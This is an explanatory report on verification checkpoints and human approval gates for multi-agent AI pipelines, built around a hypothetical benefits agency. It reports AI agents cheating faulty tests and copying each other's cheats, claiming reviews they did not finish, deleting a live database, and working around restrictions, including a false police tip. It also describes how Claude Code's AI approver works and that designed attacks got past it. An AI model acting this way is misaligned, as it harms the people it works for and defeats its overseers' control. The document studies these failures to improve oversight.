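Experiments suggest that late checks are much weaker than early ones. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it for consistency. They altered 346 figures after the first stage. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, a wrong cost figure might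 have been used to calculate a growth rate, which the report then described as cost pressure.

In a second experiment, software compared the agents' figures with reference figures. When it did this after every handoff, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when it checked only at the end and 60.7% when there was no check. The design favours early checks, because no agent remained to correct the errors found at the end. Many real pipelines also lack correct figures to compare with. The first checkpoint detected 75.4% of the errors and all three together detected 76.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from checking the figures before another agent used them. The benefits agency should therefore check the evidence agent's income figure before the assessment agent sees it.

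Finding an error did not always lead to a corrected report. In about a third of the cases where the check flagged an error, the next agent left out the wrong figure but did not insert the right one. Those cases count against *q*, as Li and colleagues define it.

### Measuring reliability, and getting it wrong

Li and colleagues say that *p* and *q* can be validated only in each deployment. To estimate *p*, the agency could run old claims through its pipeline and have caseworkers check each unit against the original documents. If the test units are independent, 59 correct units in a row support a *p* of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, because a less reliable system would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Supporting a *p* of at least 0.99 with the same confidence takes 299 in a row. To estimate *q*, the agency could plant known errors and count how many each checkpoint corrects,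 along with any correct work it spoils.

The value of *p* has to hold in every situation the calculation covers, not just on average. Suppose the evidence agent reads 98% of ordinary payslips correctly but only 70% of those with back pay. If one payslip in twenty has back pay, the average is still above 96%, but checkpoints spaced for that average would be much too far apart for the back-pay claims. The marking used to estimate *p* also has to be right. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites a review in which experts found labelling errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of database questions used to test AI systems.

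Published measurements are a starting point for estimating *p*. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, and Li and colleagues suggest calibrating such figures to a particular task. But METR's figures include the agent's recovery from its own errors during a run, so they do not give *p* directly.

If the agency believes *p* is 0.95 and it is really 0.90, a stretch of 13 units is sure to be correct only 25% of the time instead of 51%, and the checkpoints should be six units apart. In the 100-unit example, the limit on the overall risk rises from 3.8% to 5.8%. Misjudging *q* is much worse, because the limit rises to 56% if the checkpoints correct 80% of faulty stretches instead of 99%. An organisation that can measure only one of the two carefully should probably measure how often its checkpoints correct faulty stretches.

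### Where pipelines go wrong

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a study from 2025, sorted the failures in 1,642 traces, or records of runs, into 14 kinds. The traces came from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The failures fall into three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Agents ignore the task specification or repeat steps |
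| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Agents fail to ask for clarification or drift off the task |
| Task verification | About 24% | Agents stop too early, or check the work badly or not at all |

A language model labelled the traces, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The shares describe only the failures the model found, so they do not measure how often pipelines fail. Li and colleagues match each category to a place for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the test of whether the joint work is finished. On these figures, an organisation that checks only the finished work is checking far from where most failures start.

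*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer and larger taxonomy that covers 3,211 failed runs and has 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category, but finding nearly all the detailed ones took about 2,000. An operator could therefore learn the main ways its pipeline fails from a few dozen failed runs, but would probably miss rare failures.

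An agent may not use the right evidence even when it has it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined single handoffs in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct a wrong message. The message still made the agent more likely to give that particular wrong answer. As a simple precaution in the benefits pipeline, a checking agent could calculate the income from the payslip before it sees the evidence agent's figure, and software could then compare the two.

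### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing special code to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

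When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who then saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer judged each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents still cheated. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

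Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted label as permission, which fits the finding that they copied the same cheat more often when it was labeled accepted. The shared record also shows agents how to cheat, since each cheat in it is working code that passes a test only a cheat can pass. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. If so, removing rejected work from the record should help, but Vaid has not yet tested this.

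Warnings worked better, but only if they came early. In teams with one cheater and no labels on the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

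Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. Starting a new agent between tasks may be an easy safeguard.

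The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied widely between models. With gpt-4.1, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, while with gpt-5.6-terra it started at 17% and reached 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents had an unusually strong reason to cheat because honest code always failed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how quickly one bad example can spread under those conditions, but not how often this happens in real work.

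The equivalent in the benefits pipeline would be an evidence agent that closes a difficult claim by filling in a plausible income. If the shared log shows the claim as complete, other agents may treat this shortcut as an acceptable way to meet the March deadline.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

A second AI model is a cheap checker, but it is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the agent's. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had models judge the same fixed claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. Suppose an agent and its checker are each wrong about 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong about 3.3% of the time, and if they were wrong about exactly the same claims, 10%. The paper cites earlier research in which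 errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Three leading models from different companies checked agents' work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But some overlap would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often each model is wrong. For example, two independent checkers that each misjudge a fifth of the items would share about 11% of their combined errors. The models therefore made largely different mistakes, but this does not show that their errors were independent.

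*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of software and documentation with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different company's model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original. The records for the same-model reviews don't include the model's raw output, which makes the comparison less certain. Even the mixed pair missed 43.3% of the errors, so a *q* of 0.99 looks optimistic for work of this kind.

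### Models that favour their own work

A model checking its own work may also be too lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the correctness or risk of an action, either straight after taking it or in a new conversation where a user presented it. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own earlier turn. In a coding test, ratings made in a new conversation separated working code from broken code with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to produce the bias, so where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than what the model is told about who wrote it.

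Reviewing in a new conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but perhaps not a large one. In Song's data, it was not significantly better than reviewing in the original session. The two experiments measured different things, since Song asked models to find errors and Khullar and colleagues asked them for ratings.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does not remove a model's preference for its own kind of answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias slightly, by about 8%.

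### When the evidence itself misleads

Changing the checker may do little if the evidence is misleading. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents simulated paperwork tasks, such as recording whether a doctor had been told about a finding. Many of the files contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outside letter that named the wrong side of the body. Without extra checks, agents made a serious error in 19.4% of attempts. Fixed rules, such as checking that a cited document was current, reduced this to 16.7%, although that change could be due to chance. Adding an AI checker reduced it to 13.2%.

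About two-thirds of the actions that the combined checks blocked were correct. Agents could revise and resubmit, so blocking them did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, but in a hospital each block could take up somebody's time. The researchers also replaced the checker, a fairly small model, with a much stronger one for two of the agents. One of those agents had been using the same model as its checker. The stronger checker did not reduce errors further for either agent.

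The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts where there was one, and more than half of the false statements they wrote in those attempts cited it. The rules could check whether a letter existed and belonged to the right patient, but not whether it named the correct side.

AI checkers may also report checks they did not make. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. The paper recommends that a checker list what it checked and where, and state its confidence separately. Ordinary software can then compare that list with the log of files the checker opened.

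### Which checks to automate

Li and colleagues would automate a check when the available information is enough to determine the answer and someone has validated the method, as in proof checking or payment reconciliation. People still have to check that the specification matches the goal, but they can do that at the design stage instead of during every run. If automatic checks cover only part of what matters, the organisation should also audit a sample against reliable answers. The principal should decide when the standard itself is in dispute.

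In the benefits pipeline, the division might look like this:

| Check | What it needs | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded income matches the payslip | The payslip and the rule on back pay | Software, or an AI checker that has not seen the first figure |
| The payslip is genuine | Confirmation from the employer or tax office | Software with access to their records; otherwise a caseworker |
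| A cited court ruling exists | A database of judgments | Software |
| The ruling supports the refusal | The full judgment | An AI checker, with a lawyer reviewing a sample |
| Refusals are accurate overall | A random sample with independently established answers | Caseworkers, with software to choose the sample |
| An unclear claim should wait past the deadline | The leadership's priorities | Software where the agenda settles it; otherwise the leadership |

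The first four checks depend mainly on access to the right document, and a person has no special advantage once software has that access. For the sample of refusals, people supply the answers, and the agency can measure everything else against them, including its AI checkers. If the answers came from the same model the pipeline uses, any mistake that appeared in both would be counted as correct.

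A human reviewer has the same limitation as an automated one. A caseworker who sees only "income above limit" cannot tell the back-pay claim from an ordinary refusal, however experienced or careful she is. She also needs the payslip and enough time to read it.

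## Actions that need a person's approval first

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an authorised check allows it. Without one, a caseworker who has the payslip and enough time to read it can still be too late. If the action agent has already sent the refusal and stopped the payment, she can correct the file, but the claimant has missed a rent payment.

Approval gates take up people's time, so the agency has to choose where to put them. If one caseworker had to approve the decisions on all 200 claims a day, she would have two and a quarter minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If she had to approve only the refusals, and there were 60 of them, she would have seven and a half minutes for each.

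### Which actions to hold

The most obvious reason to require approval is that an action can't be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. It recommends stricter controls on sending and deleting. Some actions that the benefits agency can reverse in its database still have permanent effects on people. Staff can restart a payment in seconds, but they can't undo an eviction caused by missed payments. It also matters whether anyone will notice a mistake in time. Routine accounting may reveal an overpayment, but a wrongly refused claimant may believe the refusal letter.

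Severity needs to be considered separately, because many irreversible actions, such as sending a letter that acknowledges a claim, are too trivial to need approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm by the company's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The agency would need its own scale, on which causing someone to lose their home would score near the top.

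An action that affects outsiders deserves more caution than one that affects only the organisation running the agent. Outsiders, such as the claimant's landlord, did not choose the system, can't read its logs and usually have no way to stop it.

Contested values are a reason to require a person's approval even when an action is reversible. For example, whether an agency should recover an overpayment from a family already in arrears depends on how much weight it gives to public money and to hardship. Someone with authority over the goal should decide that.

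Some decisions need a signature from a person who can answer for them. Li and colleagues' examples are medical sign-off, judicial decisions and the release of safety-critical engineering. Where rules require a signature, a more accurate model does not remove the need for it, because the rules exist to make someone accountable for the decision as well as to ensure it is right.

### When a gate is worth its cost

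Li and colleagues cite the Off-Switch Game, a mathematical model of when a robot gains from leaving a person able to switch it off. Let *U* be the value of carrying out a proposed action, compared with zero for leaving it undone. The machine is unsure of *U*. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, that person blocks the action whenever *U* is negative, and the expected value becomes E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never lower than the value of acting at once or of doing nothing:

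E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose 10% of the pipeline's proposed refusals are wrong, and a correct refusal scores 1, a wrong one scores −20, and a claim left open scores 0. Sending every refusal automatically then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1 per claim. A perfect reviewer, who approves every correct refusal and leaves the other claims open, raises the average to 0.9.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If the caseworker approves every correct refusal but catches only a fraction *r* of the wrong ones, the value is 0.9 − 2(1 − *r*), which is above zero only if she catches more than 55% of them. Below that, the agency would do better to leave every proposed refusal open than to send the ones she approves. The figures are invented and don't account for her time, but they show why an agency should measure how well its reviewers perform before it relies on them.

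### Five tiers of task

Li and colleagues grade each stage of a task on four dimensions:

- Output verifiability (*V*) is high if a check can cover the stated standard for every output, medium if it covers only a sample or part of the standard, and low if the work mostly needs judgement in context.
- Chain length and irreversibility (*R*) is high for long chains or major irreversible actions, and low for short work that is easy to repair.
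- Goal contestability (*C*) is high if people substantially disagree about the aim, and low if the aim is settled.
- Accountability weight (*A*) is high for decisions with serious consequences or a formal sign-off, where a designated authority is accountable. It is low if the outside consequences are minor.

They then describe five tiers, with a typical set of grades for each (H for high, M for medium, L for low):

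| Tier | *V* | *R* | *C* | *A* | Examples | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | H | L | L | L–M | Proof checking, settling accounts | Review of the specification and the checker at the design stage |
| 2. Statistically auditable | M | M | L–M | M | Content triage, risk screening | Design of regular sample audits |
| 3. Long-chain, open-ended | L–M | H | M | M–H | Automated operations, long-running agents | Checks along the run and before irreversible actions |
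| 4. Goal-generating | Not applicable | M | H | H | Research agendas, policy goals | The principal's decision on the goal |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | M | H | M–H | H | Medical and judicial decisions | Final sign-off where rules require an answerable person |

Verifiability does not apply in tier 4 because the standard for checking the work does not exist yet.

A task can belong to several tiers. A coding agent's work may be in tier 1 when software checks whether the code compiles, and in tier 2 when engineers test samples of the code's broader behaviour. It is also in tier 3 if it involves a long sequence of edits, tier 4 if people still have to decide what the product should do, and tier 5 if a regulator must approve the release. The higher tiers add human decisions but keep the automatic checks.

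The benefits pipeline might receive these grades:

| Step | *V* | *R* | *C* | *A* | Tier | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract income from a payslip | H | M | L | M | 1, with tier 2 audits for forged documents | None for each case |
| Apply the benefit rules and propose a result | M–H | M | L–M | M | 1 for fixed rules, 2 where they need interpretation | None for each case |
| Review the proposal for unfair treatment | L | M | M–H | M | 2, or 4 if the standard of fairness is in dispute | Leadership settles disputed standards |
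| Decide how to treat unclear claims near the deadline | Not applicable | M | H | H | 4 | Leadership decides once, then reviews the results |
| Pay an award | H | M | L | M | 1 and 2 | Only above a set amount |
| Send a refusal and stop a payment | M | H | M | H | 3 and 5 | Caseworker approves each one |

Awards and refusals come from the same calculation but have different approval requirements, because a wrong refusal can make a household lose its home, whereas the agency can recover some of the public money lost to a wrong award. An official more worried about fraud might want a person to approve large awards too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are qualitative judgements and give no formula for turning four grades into a tier, so the agency should record its reasons for each grade and for the tier.

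Tier 4 decisions do not have to queue for individual approval. Once the leadership has ruled that an unclear claim should wait past the deadline, software can apply the ruling to 20 claims a day. Tier 5 decisions do have to queue if the rules require a signature on each refusal.

The agency can also send unusual cases to a person earlier. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives a welfare example. If a system finds that income records conflict with what a claimant declared, or finds signs of hardship without supporting documents, it should alert a person and hand over the case when necessary. The EDPS warns that systems don't do this reliably unless designers build in a way to detect such cases. A test that only compares income figures might still miss the back-pay claim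 if the claimant also declared €2,600.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database without authorisation during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. The user had told the agent about the freeze, but the agent still had access to the database. A gate that blocked deletions until a person approved them would have stopped the agent whether or not it obeyed the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Separation is often better than a gate, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, so no approval is needed.

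Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

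In one case, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip indicating it might have information. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

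Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions for this task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. A list of forbidden actions works only if its author anticipates every harmful action. A rule requiring a person's approval before any submission to an outside website would have covered the police form, even if no one had anticipated it.

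Most of the other behaviours had a different cause, which Anthropic calls persistence. Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. More detailed instructions may not help much in these cases, because the agent had already met a restriction. The organisation needs a limit the agent cannot change or avoid. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

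### How software decides when to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set which actions need their approval. In the product's documentation, *permission modes* describes three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching action proceed, an ask rule stops and asks the user, and a deny rule blocks the action. These rules are predictable and take little compute, but they can miss what a command will do because they more easily match its wording, and the same command can delete a temporary file or a year's work.

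Claude Code therefore has an "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides about most actions that the rules leave open. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder mostly don't need a decision. For other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the model reviews the same information again and writes out its reasoning, which clears many false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the model, and hostile instructions on a web page can't reach the model directly. But this also means the model sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a detail in a file or made it up.

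The hardest part is deciding what the user has authorised. Auto mode treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission. To approve a blocked action, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. In most cases where the approving model let a dangerous action through, it had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. A benefits agency could have the same problem with "clear the backlog", which does not authorise refusing people whose documents are missing.

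Some actions stay off limits even if the approving model concludes that the user wants them. Deny rules apply in every mode, and in auto mode the model is designed never to approve a certain category of actions, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take an action in that category, the user has to leave auto mode or do it personally. Anthropic also recommends setting a deny rule instead of stating a limit such as "don't push" in the conversation. The approving model follows stated limits by rereading the conversation, but the software may shorten a long conversation and remove the message that contained the limit.

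#### Approving a plan or each action

In plan mode, Claude Code reads files, explores and writes a proposal. In most sessions, it can't edit anything until the user approves the proposal. The user can then let it carry out the plan in auto mode or choose to approve each edit.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. People may read plans more carefully. Plans also give them more to disagree with, such as the approach, the scope and the order of work, while most single actions are routine and safe. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributes, but they suggest that people use plan approval to change what agents do.

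The weakness of approving a plan is that the agent writes it before knowing everything it will find. An approved plan to "refuse claims over the income limit" would have let the agent refuse the back-pay claim. The agency could approve a plan for each type of claim and still hold each refusal until a caseworker has checked the payslip and the calculation.

#### What happens when nobody answers

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and goes back to asking the user. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying variations of a blocked action until one gets through. If no person is available, as in an overnight run, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work. The software also blocks an action if the approving model returns no verdict.

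The benefits agency needs an equivalent rule for its queue. If the caseworker is ill and 60 refusals wait overnight, they should still be waiting in the morning. If the system treated silence as approval after 24 hours, it would only delay refusals that nobody had reviewed. Holding a decision can also do harm, since a new claimant receives nothing while she waits, so the agency needs a second person who can approve decisions and a rule for provisional payments.

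Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

A gate in front of one agent does little good if that agent can pass the work to another that has no gate. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent which delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs, a practice that security engineers call privilege attenuation. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the agency allows the orchestrator, *P*₁ the set the orchestrator passes to the evidence agent, and *P*₂ the set the evidence agent passes to a helper, then

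*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀.

Each set of permissions lies within the one before it, so a long chain can't create authority that the agency never gave. In the benefits pipeline, the evidence agent could read one claimant's payslips until that claim closes, but not change them or open anyone else's file.

The rule covers only permissions that pass down the chain, so it does not stop the evidence agent from getting the action agent to make a payment for it, which is known as a confused deputy problem. One remedy is to allow such a request only if both agents' permissions cover it. The evidence agent has no authority to pay, so the action agent would have to decline.

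Tomašev and colleagues would also limit how long permissions last. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In fields such as healthcare, it should receive access only for a specific task and only when the task requires it, with a person's approval where appropriate. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system should cancel permissions along the whole chain. They add that permission to do a task need not include permission to delegate it, because an agent that reads payslips well may be bad at judging which other agents to trust.

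*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes other conditions on delegation. Delegation can hold only if certain facts are true, or pass through at most *K* agents. Group delegation requires several principals to approve, such as two out of three. The agency could let the orchestrator delegate document searches through two further agents, but let nobody delegate a refusal.

Narrow permissions blocked many necessary actions in the *MasDrift* experiments. An agent therefore needs a way to ask the principal, or a service acting for the principal, for a permission it lacks. Otherwise it will get stuck or look for a way around the restriction.

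Claude Code's approving model checks delegation at three points. It examines the task before a subagent starts, the subagent's actions while it works, and its record and report when it finishes. The first check is needed because a subagent receives the lead agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so anything the lead agent invented looks authorised. If the last check finds a problem, the lead agent still receives the report, with a warning attached. The subagent works under the same block and allow rules as the main session, so it cannot loosen them, but the rules are not narrowed to its task.

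Even a subagent with the right permissions may carry out a bad instruction. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If each agent in a chain accepts anything that breaks no firm rule, a small misunderstanding can pass from the first agent to the last. The researchers want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous in context, and to question it or ask a person.

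The agency can impose all these limits only on agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the action agent sends a payment request to a bank's agent, the agency can limit the request but can influence the bank's permissions only through a contract or shared rules. A person should therefore approve the request before it leaves the agency.

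### What the law reserves for people

Legal rules on automated decisions more often require that a person can intervene than that a person approves each action beforehand. Some are binding, and others are advice or political commitments:

| Rule | Status | Approval before the action | Intervention or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | No general approval step, but a ban on most fully automated decisions with serious effects | A right to human intervention and to contest the decision under some exceptions |
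| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but the duties apply later | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification | Overseers must be able to override or stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Binding since February 2025 | A court or independent authority must authorise police use of live biometric identification in public | Urgent use may start first, with a request within 24 hours |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Recommended for high-stakes and irreversible actions | Recommended monitoring and audits |

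#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing benefit does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally need a national law that permits the automation and provides its own safeguards.

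Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which raises the question of how much a person has to do for a decision to fall outside it. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a score, and a bank then refused a loan. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the affected person does not have to object first.

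The case concerned two separate organisations, but the reasoning could also apply within a single pipeline. If the caseworker almost always follows the assessment agent's proposal, a court might treat the proposal as the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

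The EDPS draws the same practical conclusion, although its paper is guidance and expressly offers no legal interpretation. It advises organisations to presume that a process is automated when people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to design oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the score.

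In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This right helps a claimant challenge a refusal afterwards, but it does not stop the refusal from being sent.

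#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would cover the benefits pipeline. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

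None of this generally requires a caseworker to approve every refusal. An agency could try to comply with a human on the loop, if that person could actually detect and reverse a wrong refusal in time. The agency would find this hard to show for an action that takes effect within seconds.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. The operator may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A false match could do some of the most harm in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but the law makes an exception for these uses where EU or national law considers the two-person rule disproportionate.

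These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

#### Singapore's framework

Singapore's IMDA framework, which is closer to design guidance than law, recommends that organisations define when an agent needs a person's approval. The cases it lists include high-stakes actions such as changing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as permanent deletion or payment, unusual behaviour, and actions that exceed a user's own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. It also recommends making approval requests short and clear enough for people to act on.

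These categories overlap heavily with the criteria above, but they barely cover contested values. An organisation could follow them closely, requiring a person's approval for every payment and deletion, and still let an orchestrator decide that unclear claims should fail.

#### Weapons

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, though the laws of war still apply. Many governments support keeping people in control of the use of force but disagree about what that requires. The US military's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It required senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before deployment, but it did not require a person to approve every target.

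In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, with no procedure for checking whether either country keeps it.

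## How well human reviewers catch errors

An approval gate protects the claimant only if the reviewer notices when a refusal is wrong. Much of the direct evidence on how often reviewers notice errors comes from software development, where many people approve or reject an agent's actions all day.

### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its actions. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

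The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's AI approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%). Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start.

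The testers had no work of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a real project. The test also covered only openly dangerous commands, so it gives little evidence about how well reviewers catch plausible mistakes like the back-pay sum. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, which it was about to make the default for many users. It reports no false-alarm rate from this test for either the testers or auto mode, even though a reviewer who rejected every request would have scored 100%.

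Auto mode missed 7% of the attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The experiment also did not test how well people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Anthropic still advises people to review those changes.

### Approval in ordinary use

A careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code does not by itself prove carelessness. The planted command is better evidence that many people approve without reading.

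Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

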